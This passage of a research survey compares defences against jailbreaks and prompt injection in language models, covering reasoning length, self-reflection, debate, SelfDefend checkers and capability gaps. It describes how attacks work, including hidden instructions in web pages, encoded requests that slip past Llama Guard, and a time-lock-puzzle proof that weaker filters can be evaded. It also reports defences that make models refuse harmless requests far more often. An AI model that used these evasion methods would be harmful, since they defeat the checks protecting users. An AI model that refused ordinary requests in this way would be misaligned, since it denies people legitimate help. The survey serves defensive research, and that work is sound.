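The success on the base model is surprising given *Bleeding Pathways* (2025), which reports that open models often fail to distinguish harmful content even after writing several harmful tokens. The paper attributes this to a shortage of training examples in which a harmful beginning leads to a safe ending. Both findings could hold if a model recognises harm better when prompted to check for it. Progressive Self-Reflection makes the target model pause and assess its answer, which it doesn't do when it is only continuing the text. If so, a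 developer can't rely on a model to detect harm in its own answer without such a prompt.

### Balancing security, cost and usefulness

Wang and colleagues compared 13 versions of existing defences on five measures: the share of attacks passing the defence, attack success, delay, graphics memory use and false positives. They rescaled each measure to a range of 0 to 1 and averaged the results. No defence was best on every measure, and the ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each one.

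PromptGuard, a small classifier that reads only the request, ranked first. It was fast and used almost no extra memory, but it only reduced the success rate across all nine attacks from 23.7% to 16.3%. Llama Guard, used to check answers, ranked second, although attacks still succeeded 22.5% of the time. GuardReasoner, used to check requests, had the lowest attack success rate, 13.5%, but ranked last because it reasons at length before each verdict and needs a lot of memory. SmoothLLM ranked above it despite making attacks more successful than they were with no defence.

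These averages include two attacks spread over several messages, one of which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Computing overhead makes up two fifths of the overall score, so the score is a poor guide for a service whose main concern is safety. For such a service, the checkers that read both the request and the answer look better than their ranks suggest. Used this way, WildGuard reduced attack success to 15.8% and GuardReasoner to 14.1%, with similarly low false positives, but GuardReasoner caused the longest delay of any defence tested.

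## Letting one model reason longer

Splitting a check into steps, calling a critic and pausing an answer all make the system generate more text before the user receives anything. A rival view is that this extra computation is what improves protection, and that one model can get the same benefit by reasoning longer, without separate roles or a second model. AutoDefense's single-agent version fits this view because it protected nearly as well as the three-agent version.

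### OpenAI's experiments with o1

The main evidence comes from an OpenAI paper, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). It tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers requested different levels of reasoning effort and measured how much computation the models used. They did not train the models against the attacks or describe the attacks to them.

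Most of the tasks had an unambiguous rule. In one group, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply the correct answer by seven. In another task, the model used a web page to answer a question, and the attacker had hidden instructions in the page to output a particular word.

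For an attack of fixed strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned longer. Stronger attacks, with more examples or more attempts, required more reasoning to stop. The success rate sometimes rose at very low levels of reasoning, probably because the model first needed enough computation to carry out the attacker's instructions. More reasoning also helped in nearly all tasks against attackers who used the model's weights to optimise their input, although a large enough optimised input still worked.

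For jailbreaks, the researchers combined 60 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, with 35 known jailbreaks. An average over all the answers could hide a jailbreak that works very well on a few requests, so they scored only the worst tenth. Let *W*ᵢ be the average safety score of the worst 10% of answers to request *i*. The measure, called goodness@0.1, is

(*W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*₆₀) / 60.

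This represents an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best on each request and picks one of them at random. The score rose almost steadily with the amount of reasoning.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five effort levels without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts per level, then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had succeeded at the other four.

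| Effort level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The model took about twice as many attempts to break at the highest level of reasoning effort as at the lowest, but the levels in between hardly differed. Nearly one in five jailbreak prompts that worked at other levels also worked at the highest.

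### Ambiguous policies and unproductive reasoning

More reasoning did not help where the policy was ambiguous. Zaremba and colleagues let an attacking model rewrite harmful requests and learn from its failures. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Many of the rewritten requests showed no harmful intent and asked for information with legitimate uses, so answering them may not have broken OpenAI's policy. But the grader compared each answer with the original request and still counted it as harmful. In a similar test, the grader flagged a general account of how people commit plagiarism.

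Zaremba and colleagues attribute these results to a mismatch between the grader and the policy, not to a lack of robustness. That is a fair description of the model's behaviour, but an attacker who gets useful information this way has still succeeded.

They compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. A judge with more time can apply a clear law more reliably, but can't settle what an unclear law should have said. In their account, a safe answer requires that the model can tell instructions from data, that a policy exists, that the model knows the policy, and that it can apply the policy to an unusual request. Their experiments show that reasoning helps the model apply the policy.

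A model can also reason too little or unproductively. One attack made o1-mini reason less than usual, which left it more vulnerable, though the attack had less effect on o1-preview. A developer could detect this by monitoring for unusually short reasoning. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model gets caught in unproductive loops, although difficult prompts might cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

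The benefit also depends on the model's earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra computation improved robustness most in models that were already fairly robust, and model size did not explain this. If the proposal is right, longer reasoning can supplement safety training but can't replace it.

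### Imagining the attack before answering

A developer can also prompt an ordinary model to reason about safety. Rashid, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Can Handle It*, call their version Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation, or ASE. It has three steps:

1. The model describes three hypothetical situations in which the user's request could be part of an attack.
2. It writes a defensive strategy for each situation.
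3. It reads the original request again, along with this analysis, and writes a careful answer. The user sees only the answer.

The scenarios are meant to make the model cautious before it answers, and they don't have to identify the real attack. The researchers sent 20,000 jailbreaks to four models and used OpenAI's o3 as the grader. In the table, a bare refusal is one sentence with no explanation.

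| Model | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, ASE | Bare refusals, no defence | Bare refusals, ASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.25% | 0.68% | 88.27% | 10.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.43% | 3.15% | 23.23% | 18.06% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 79.52% | 5.97% | 13.5% | 6.63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.53% | 2.2% | 71.35% | 3.95% |

The models may not have refused less often even though bare refusals fell, because a refusal with an explanation counts as a safe answer. The table gives no false positive rate because every prompt was a jailbreak. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions rose by one to five percentage points, which suggests that ASE does little harm to ordinary factual answers.

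But some answers to harmless questions may become less useful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a brief answer about the biggest university in the country. With ASE, GPT-4o correctly points out that the user hasn't named a country, but it also warns at length about misinformation and exploitation.

ASE stopped only slightly more jailbreaks than Zhang and colleagues' intention analysis, which uses two calls. On GPT-4o, harmful answers fell to 0.96% with intention analysis and 0.68% with ASE. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rates were 3.42% and 2.2%. The methods differed more in style, with intention analysis giving bare refusals to more than 90% of the jailbreaks.

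ASE also makes every request slower, including harmless ones. When GPT-4o summarised news articles, ASE increased its average output, including the hidden analysis, from 272 to 695 tokens and the total time from 2.2 to 7.2 seconds.

### Inserting a reflection into the reasoning

ReasoningGuard intervenes once, during the reasoning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Guard*, observed that reasoning models often recognise a harmful request at first but then produce harmful details later in their reasoning. Their system works as follows:

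1. It monitors the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. A token that attracts unusually high attention often marks the point where the model stops restating the request and starts working on it.
2. At that point, the system inserts a short phrase that interrupts the model, reminds it to be responsible and asks whether it should answer at all.
3. The model begins ten possible continuations. The system keeps the one that pays the most attention to the inserted phrase, and the model continues from there.

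The main tests used two small DeepSeek-R1 models, with two sets of plain harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. Averaged across all six, the share of harmful final answers fell from 46.4% to 4.6% on the Qwen-based model and from 41.8% to 5.7% on the Llama-based one. An ordinary safety reminder reduced the averages only to 19.7% and 29.8%. The tests were small, apparently with about 50 prompts each, since most of the individual results move in steps of two percentage points.

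ReasoningGuard helped less on some other models. On SorryBench, one of the two sets of plain requests, it reduced the share of harmful answers from 52.3% to 36.4% for QwQ-32B and from 29.5% to 22.7% for Phi-4-reasoning.

ReasoningGuard added only 5% to 9% to generation time. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 92.9% to 84.5% for the Qwen-based model and rose slightly for the Llama-based model. The method requires access to the model's internal signals, so a developer can't add it to a model available only through a commercial interface.

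The researchers also moved the inserted phrase to different places. The table shows results for final answers from the Llama-based model. A higher XSTest score means the model is better at avoiding excessive refusal.

| Position of the phrase | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, SorryBench | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 4% | 24% | 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 4% | 45% | 0.84 |
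| Chosen by attention | 2% | 16% | 0.81 |

The same reminder therefore had very different effects in different positions, which is hard to explain by the amount of text alone. At the start, it made the model refuse too many harmless requests, probably because the model had not yet worked out what the user wanted.

### When attackers can see or influence the reasoning

In its experiments, OpenAI judged the final answer and assumed that the attacker could not read the reasoning. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They tested 12 open reasoning models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. If a model was about to stop before reaching its budget, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and once it reached the budget, they made it answer.

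Longer reasoning helped against prompt injection when only the final answer was counted. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the injected instructions with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. Its success at protecting a secret contained in its instructions also rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts in these tests explicitly told the models what to ignore or protect. Longer reasoning made little difference on plain harmful requests, which came without such a rule. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

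The results reversed when the researchers examined the reasoning itself. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of prompt-injection cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the injected task fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its protection of secrets fell by about 60%. The models' scores on harmful requests dropped by 20% to 40%.

Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being harmful, whatever came before it, the probability that *L* tokens include a harmful one is at least

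1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*.

If *p* is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption is strong, since a model that has begun to refuse may have almost no chance of writing anything harmful. But the bound shows why a long text is harder to keep safe throughout than a short one.

The harm from unwanted content in a model's visible reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. A secret is leaked once it appears there, and harmful instructions may be as useful there as in the final answer. But most prompt injections aim to change what the system does, so they fail if the model considers the injected task and then rejects it.

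Hiding the reasoning does not solve the problem if the model can call tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could make calls while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in 100% of cases with 100 reasoning tokens, but in only about 87% with 8,000. A safeguard that checks only the final answer would be too late to stop unsafe calls, so a developer would need to check each call before it runs. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, participants extracted it at least ten times each from o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

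### How much newer models deliberate

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, question whether reasoning models use their reasoning to make safety decisions. They tested four open models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first reasoning token, could predict whether the model would eventually refuse. It ranked a refusal above a compliant answer 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

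When the researchers kept the first 20% of a chain of thought and generated the rest several times, the model nearly always made the same decision. Forcing it to reason past the point where it would normally stop also had no effect. Turning reasoning on didn't change the usual decision for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models answered both kinds of request more often, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

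Ri and colleagues also tested three defences that insert safety reflection during generation. One was Progressive Self-Reflection, which had reduced attack success on ordinary models to below 6% in tests by Phan and colleagues. Ri and colleagues did not test ReasoningGuard.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, no defence | Harmful requests answered, with reflection | Harmless requests refused, no defence | Harmless requests refused, with reflection |
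|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 86.9% | 6.0% | 6.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 43.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 32.7% | 38.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 29.8% | 44.9% | 42.7% |

On the two models where reflection clearly reduced harmful answers, it also greatly increased refusals of harmless requests. This looks more like what Long and colleagues call a safety shift, a general move toward refusing, than better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests. The researchers chose difficult prompts, so the rates don't represent ordinary use.

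Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found a large benefit in a different setting, where the model had to work out from a longer text that the request was harmful. They varied the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's open GPT-oss models. With no unrelated text around the request, GPT-oss-120b avoided full compliance in 72% of cases at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. With 64,000 tokens of context, the rates were 12%, 40% and 63%. Going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

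They also classified the reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b. It failed to recognise the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. It recognised the harm but complied anyway in 20.3% of cases at low effort and 10.0% at high effort.

These findings are compatible. A model needs reasoning to find the harm if it first has to work out what the user is asking for. When the harm is obvious from the request, the model may decide before it writes any reasoning, so reasoning longer would help little. A built-in effort setting may also produce more useful reasoning than forcing a model to continue after it has finished.

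The content of the reasoning probably matters as well as its length. *RAPO* (2026) measured the share of a model's reasoning that concerned safety on a set of attacked requests. The share was 27.9% when the model refused and 15.7% when the jailbreak succeeded, and it fell as attacks became more complex. This correlation doesn't show that reasoning about safety causes refusals, since a model that is already going to refuse will naturally write more about safety.

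Published comparisons of commercial models with reasoning on and off mostly concern prompt injection and show small differences. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes the model's safety tests. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, attackers hijacked the browser agent in 31.5% of attempts. With safeguards, the rate was 0.5% with reasoning on and zero with it off. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on another Anthropic system card, attacks on Claude Mythos Preview in computer-use tests succeeded 0.43% of the time with extended reasoning and 0.39% with standard reasoning.

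The choice of model matters far more. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) describes a benchmark on which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Instructions still help. Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in its chat service improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests.

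### Telling structure from computation

A direct test would give a model the same number of tokens in three arrangements: one continuous context, several isolated contexts, and a separate call that checks or criticises the answer. If only the amount of computation matters, all three should protect about equally well. If isolation matters, the isolated contexts should do best against persuasive text, because some of them never contain that text. If a fresh reading matters, the separate call should do best even when the same model makes it. Researchers would also need to compare the arrangements at the same false positive rate.

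Two defences can write the same number of tokens but use different amounts of computation. Suppose a request is 1,000 tokens long and each defence writes 600. A single context processes 1,600 tokens. Three calls that each read the whole request and write 200 tokens process 3,600, unless the system can reuse some of the work. A second model that is larger than the target also does more computation per token.

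Rashid and colleagues come close to such a test with a shorter version of ASE, which asks for the scenarios and the strategies in one call instead of two. On GPT-4o, the shorter version reduced harmful answers from 6.25% to 2.85%, and the full version to 0.68%. The full version generated only 13% more tokens (695 against 614), which suggests that dividing the work helped beyond the extra text it produced.

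However, the researchers counted the tokens on news summaries, and the difference may have been larger on jailbreaks. Each call could also read everything from earlier calls, so the experiment tests separating the steps but not isolating their contexts. The evidence for isolation still comes mainly from Radhakrishnan and colleagues' work on misleading hints.

Ding and colleagues' results favour a single context over a separate call, since fewer attacks succeeded with SAGE than with a second call that checked the finished answer. But the two methods used different prompts, and SAGE judged the request rather than the answer.

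A developer could also divide a fixed budget among several independent lines of reasoning and take a vote. Wu and colleagues say the security of this approach is largely unexplored. Christiano's objection to running more copies on the same input would apply, since every line of reasoning would be exposed to the same attack.

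## How capable the feedback model has to be

A checker runs on every request, so its size strongly affects the cost of running the defence. Developers who favour small checkers argue that one can protect a much larger model, because recognising harm is much easier than answering any question a user might ask. Critics reply that if the checker is weaker than the target, an attacker can write a request that only the target can interpret.

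Much of the evidence is hard to interpret because "capable" can refer to a model's size, general ability or safety training. Size is the number of parameters. General ability is how well the model performs across many tasks, which researchers often estimate with exam benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or to label them. Developers usually give their largest models the most of all three, so comparing a small model with a large one seldom shows which of them mattered. But models of the same size can differ in safety training. LLaMA-2-13B has stronger safety training than Vicuna-13B, and when AutoDefense used a single agent, Vicuna-13B let through nearly three times as many attacks.

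### Debate between safe and harmful models

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and rewrite their own. Each model is a kind of critic for the others, but it gives them its own answer instead of comments on theirs. *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate* (Chern, Fan and Liu, 2024) tested whether debate makes answers safer.

Chern and colleagues took 100 opening messages from Anthropic's collection of human attempts to provoke harmful answers. Most were plain harmful requests, so the researchers simulated a jailbroken model by instructing one agent to be harmful, for instance by fixing the first words of its reply. They graded the answers with a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to recognise offensive messages. Its toxicity score is the probability that an answer is offensive, which differs from an attack success rate.

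The table gives average scores before the debate and after two rounds. The uncensored model is a version of Llama-2 that had lost most of its safety training through further fine-tuning.

| Model | Partner | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored, told to be harmful | None, reviews its own answer | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Uncensored, told to be harmful | Uncensored, told to be harmful | 0.619 | 0.532 |
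| Uncensored, told to be harmful | Uncensored, told to be harmless | 0.621 | 0.435 |
| Uncensored, told to be harmful | Safety-trained, told to be harmless | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| Base model, no instruction | None, reviews its own answer | 0.552 | 0.405 |
| Base model, no instruction | Safety-trained, told to be harmless | 0.570 | 0.427 |

The harmful model improved about twice as much with a safe partner as it did alone. Every model in the table has 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference. The partner's safety training also made little difference, since an uncensored partner that had only been told to be harmless worked almost as well. The improvement seems to have come from reading a safer answer. The base model improved no more with a partner than it did by reviewing its own answer.

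The harmful model also made its safety-trained partner less safe, raising the partner's score from 0.279 to 0.358 during their debate. The partner's answers were still safer than anything the harmful model produced, so a developer who had both models could let the safe one answer. Debate would be worthwhile only if the unsafe model were better at the user's task, and the experiment did not measure usefulness.

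Chern and colleagues also tested older OpenAI models. Read in order, the results form three pairs, and the paper's discussion confirms the last one.

| Pair | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text-davinci-003, harmless | 0.213 | 0.201 |
| 1 | text-davinci-003, harmless | 0.220 | 0.254 |
| 2 | text-curie-001, harmful | 0.782 | 0.577 |
| 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmless | 0.199 | 0.171 |
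| 3 | text-davinci-003, neutral | 0.198 | 0.671 |
| 3 | text-davinci-003, harmful | 0.672 | 0.826 |

In the third pair, a neutral model became about as toxic as its harmful partner had been at the start, and the partner became more toxic too. In the second pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted a harmful partner and made it less toxic. This is the only pair in which one model was clearly more capable than the other, but GPT-3.5 Turbo also had more safety training and an instruction to be harmless, so any of these three differences could explain the result.

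The OpenAI results are also noisy. Text-davinci-003 with a harmless instruction started at 0.405 when it worked alone and at about 0.21 in the debate, before it had read any other answer. The neutral model's deterioration is too large to dismiss as noise, but smaller differences may mean little. The model that receives the feedback probably needs some ability of its own. Text-curie-001, the weakest of the three, could not follow the instruction to review its own answer, and its score rose from 0.438 to 0.601.

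### SelfDefend and its small checkers

A checker avoids one of these risks because it returns only a verdict, so an attacker can mislead it but can't get it to help write the answer. In *SELFDEFEND*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a system that sends each request to the target and a checker at the same time. The system holds back the target's answer until the checker replies "No", meaning that it found no problem.

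Wang, Wu and colleagues wrote two prompts for the checker. With the direct prompt, the checker identifies any part of the request that breaks safety policy. With the intent prompt, it summarises what the user really wants and then judges the summary, much as in Zhang and colleagues' intention analysis. In the first version of the paper, SelfDefend reduced attack success by an average of 60% when GPT-3.5 was both target and checker, and by 83% when GPT-4 was both. In a later version, which covered more attacks, the figures were 65.7% and 88.4%. Each figure is for the prompt that worked better with that model.

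The checkers' own results are more informative, because they leave out the target's refusals. The table averages these results over the ten attacks in the later version. The GPT-3.5 checker was tested on attacks against GPT-3.5, and the other checkers were tested on attacks against GPT-4. The harmless requests came from AlpacaEval.

| Checker | Attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
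| GPT-3.5, direct prompt | 88% | 2.3% |
| GPT-3.5, intent prompt | 32% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4, direct prompt | 7% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4, intent prompt | 15% | 0.5% |
| Tuned Llama-2-7B, direct prompt | 24% | 3.1% |
| Tuned Llama-2-7B, intent prompt | 18% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard (7B) | 66% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 2 (8B) | 40% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 27% | 1.4% |

With the direct prompt, GPT-3.5 missed nearly nine attacks in ten and GPT-4 missed one in fourteen, at similar false positive rates. This looks like strong evidence that a checker has to be capable, though it can't show whether size, ability or safety training made the difference. The intent prompt closed most of the gap, partly by making GPT-4 miss more attacks. It also helped GPT-3.5 a great deal, so spelling out the steps can partly make up for a weaker checker.

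The tuned checkers are much smaller than GPT-4. To train them, Wang, Wu and colleagues collected GPT-4's replies to 38,961 requests and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on most of these examples, with a separate model for each prompt. The fairest comparison is with the first Llama Guard, which has the same base model and almost the same false positive rate as the checker tuned on the intent prompt. Llama Guard missed 66% of the attacks and the tuned checker missed 18%, so specialised training can make a large difference at a fixed size. But AlpacaEval's requests are easy to recognise as harmless, and the ranking could change on requests about sensitive subjects.

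The small tuned checker did almost as well as GPT-4 with the same prompt. The gap came entirely from two of the ten attacks. On a large set of role-play prompts, the small checker missed 28% and GPT-4 missed 2%. On harmful requests in Bengali, the small checker, whose training examples were all in English, missed 57% and GPT-4 missed 30%. On the other eight attacks, the small checker missed slightly fewer than GPT-4.

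The Bengali result illustrates the critics' objection. Training can teach a small model what counts as harmful, but the model can't apply that knowledge to text it barely understands. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports a related pattern in checkers that guard AI agents. After translation, every significant loss of detection occurred in checkers with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while every significant change at 12 billion or more was an increase in false positives. Some of the smaller checkers also blocked too much, so the paper calls the split by size a tendency rather than a threshold.

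### A theorem about weaker checkers

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of the objection. They show that a developer cannot always build an efficient checker that reads prompts before the target does.

Let *G* be any source of harmless prompts, provided that it produces enough different ones. The theorem says that there is a target model *M*′ and a source of attack prompts *G*′, which takes about as long to run as *G*, such that the prompts from *G*′ make *M*′ produce harmful answers. For any checker *F* that runs significantly faster than *M*′,

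Pr[*F* blocks a prompt from *G*′] ≈ Pr[*F* blocks a prompt from *G*],

where the difference is too small to be useful. The consequence for false positives is severe. If *F* blocks 1% of the harmless prompts, it will also block only about 1% of the attacks, and no choice of threshold can improve the trade.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, an idea from cryptography. Anyone can create one quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that can't be sped up by working on several parts at once. In the proof, the attacker locks the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the target has enough time to open and the checker does not. The attack prompt otherwise looks ordinary, and a checker that can't open the puzzle can't tell that the prompt contains one.

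The result therefore depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. The checker must use significantly less computation than the target, and it must not see the target's weights or internal signals. Ball and colleagues consider the gap in computation realistic because a checker as powerful as the target would be expensive, and developers would then need a way to check it too.

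The target in the proof is also artificial. *M*′ has a special mode in which it finds the puzzle, solves it and obeys the hidden instruction, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that this behaviour may be contrived. The theorem shows that no fast checker can protect every possible target, but not that any commercial model has such a mode or that a small checker must fail against the attacks people actually use. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the formal statement, interpreting it to mean that jailbreaks will always exist if developers spend less computation on safety than on capability.

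Ball and colleagues defend the artificial target in two ways. First, an outside body that can't inspect a model's weights needs a checker that works whatever those weights are, so one counterexample defeats a general guarantee. Second, weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until somebody exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract.

A second theorem covers checkers that read the answer. It holds even if the checker uses more computation than the target, but it assumes a kind of harm that nobody can detect quickly, such as a business plan whose consequences appear only much later. Ball and colleagues agree that a checker is easy to build when the harm is easy to see in the answer. Most jailbreak experiments concern visible harm, so the theorem has little relevance to them.

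### Disguises in practice

In practice, an attack can be simpler than a time-lock puzzle. Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which Jaiden Fairoze and his collaborators disguised forbidden requests. Several commercial chatbots decoded and answered the requests, which their filters could not decode.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) tested two older checkers on 1,097 jailbreaks in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the conference version of their work. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the jailbreaks in their original form and 66% to 88% after encoding, depending on the encoding used. ShieldGemma 2B let through 79% in their original form and 78% to 92% after encoding. These figures measure only whether a prompt passed the checker, not how often a target model would have decoded it and given a useful answer.

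Disguises also worsen the target's answers, because it has to decode the request and sometimes encode its answer while solving the problem. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly when asked normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two disguises that attackers had used against an earlier Anthropic defence. The gap between the two disguises worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

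The target and the checker therefore differ partly in reading ability and partly in how much decoding each can do without losing quality. A more capable target may lose less quality when decoding the same disguise. If so, upgrading the target while keeping the old checker would make the system easier to attack.

### What happens as attackers and targets improve

The most systematic work on capability gaps concerns attackers and targets, not checkers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals to take part would not be mistaken for a lack of skill. Each attacker then used up to four methods that imitate human jailbreakers, with up to 25 attempts per harmful request.

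They measured ability with MMLU-Pro. If the attacker scores *a* and the target scores *t*, both as proportions, the capability gap is

*δ* = log[*a*/(1 − *a*)] − log[*t*/(1 − *t*)].

For each target, they fitted a line that predicts the log-odds of attack success from the gap:

log[*s*/(1 − *s*)] = *kδ* + *b*,

where *s* is the attack success rate. The median values were *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores the same as its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 60% against a target that scores 80% succeeds on about 8%. If the scores are the other way round, it succeeds on about 71%.

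Four early Llama models, all three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3, were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, although Llama 2 also refused many harmless requests. These exceptions are some of the best evidence that safety training and general ability can protect a model separately. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

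Panfilov and colleagues also studied models as judges of harmful answers inside the attack loop. More capable judges gave scores that matched an independent grader's more closely, which supports the view that recognising harm requires some general ability. But the judges were rating answers for an attacker, and nobody was trying to deceive them.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that larger target models are more robust than smaller ones in the same family. When harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, attack success fell from 70.8% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5B) to 51.2% at 7B and 12.6% at 72B. On Llama models, it fell from 65.6% at 1B to 17.4% at 70B. The wrapping multiplied the odds of failure by roughly 7 to 20 at every size, so larger models were safer mainly because they failed less often on plain requests. At the middle of that range, a model that fails on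 2% of plain requests would fail on about 20% of wrapped ones.

### Size and robustness in classifiers

A checker is a classifier, and its results under attack can differ from a chatbot's. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers built from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained the classifiers on six tasks, such as recognising spam, and attacked them by adding short strings to the inputs.

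Without an attack, the smallest Pythia model recognised spam with 98% accuracy, and the largest with 99%. This fits the claim that recognition can be easy for a small model. Under attack, the effect of size was less consistent. On film reviews, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% on the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% on the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier account of the project by FAR.AI, the research organisation behind it, reports that random differences in training could outweigh a doubling in size, and sometimes even a tenfold increase.

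Size helped more consistently when Howe and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks that have succeeded against it. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples to become robust and were often more robust to kinds of attack they had not trained on. But they required more computation per example, so small models gained more robustness for the same amount of computation.

Attackers still had the advantage at every size tested. Suppose that reaching a 2% success rate takes an amount of computation *A*, and that the defender has spent an amount *D* on adversarial training. The results roughly followed

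*A* ∝ *D*^*c*, with *c* below 1.

If *c* were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would raise the compute an attacker needs by only about 40%. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually reverse. But they studied additional training, and a developer who runs a checker without retraining it doesn't get this benefit.

### Comparing checkers of different sizes

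Studies comparing checkers of different sizes within the same family reach conflicting conclusions. *TRACE* (2026) finds that larger base models consistently detect harm better. *UniGuard* (2026) compares versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and finds only marginal differences, which it attributes to the training signal mattering more than size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that smaller checkers are more accurate in two families.

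The table shows those two families together with scores from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which averages results over several languages. Qwen3Guard's strict setting counts borderline text as harmful, while its loose setting doesn't. The two papers used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Checker | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 82.6 (0.6B) | 86.8 (4B) | 87.1 (8B) |
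| Qwen3Guard, strict | 79.9 (0.6B) | 79.6 (4B) | 78.9 (8B) |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83.6 (0.6B) | not listed | 88.4 (8B) |
| ShieldGemma | 62.4 (2B) | not listed | 54.7 (9B) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 59.9 (1B) | not listed | 48.4 (8B) |

For Qwen3Guard, size helps on the loose setting and slightly hurts on the strict one, although the models are the same in both rows. In contrast, the developers' *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that on a different set of multilingual prompts, the 4B version beat the 0.6B version in every language on the strict setting, with mixed results on the loose one. Whether a larger checker scores better can therefore depend on the threshold and the test prompts. The larger ShieldGemma's lower accuracy might mean that it recognises harm less well, or only that it is more lenient.

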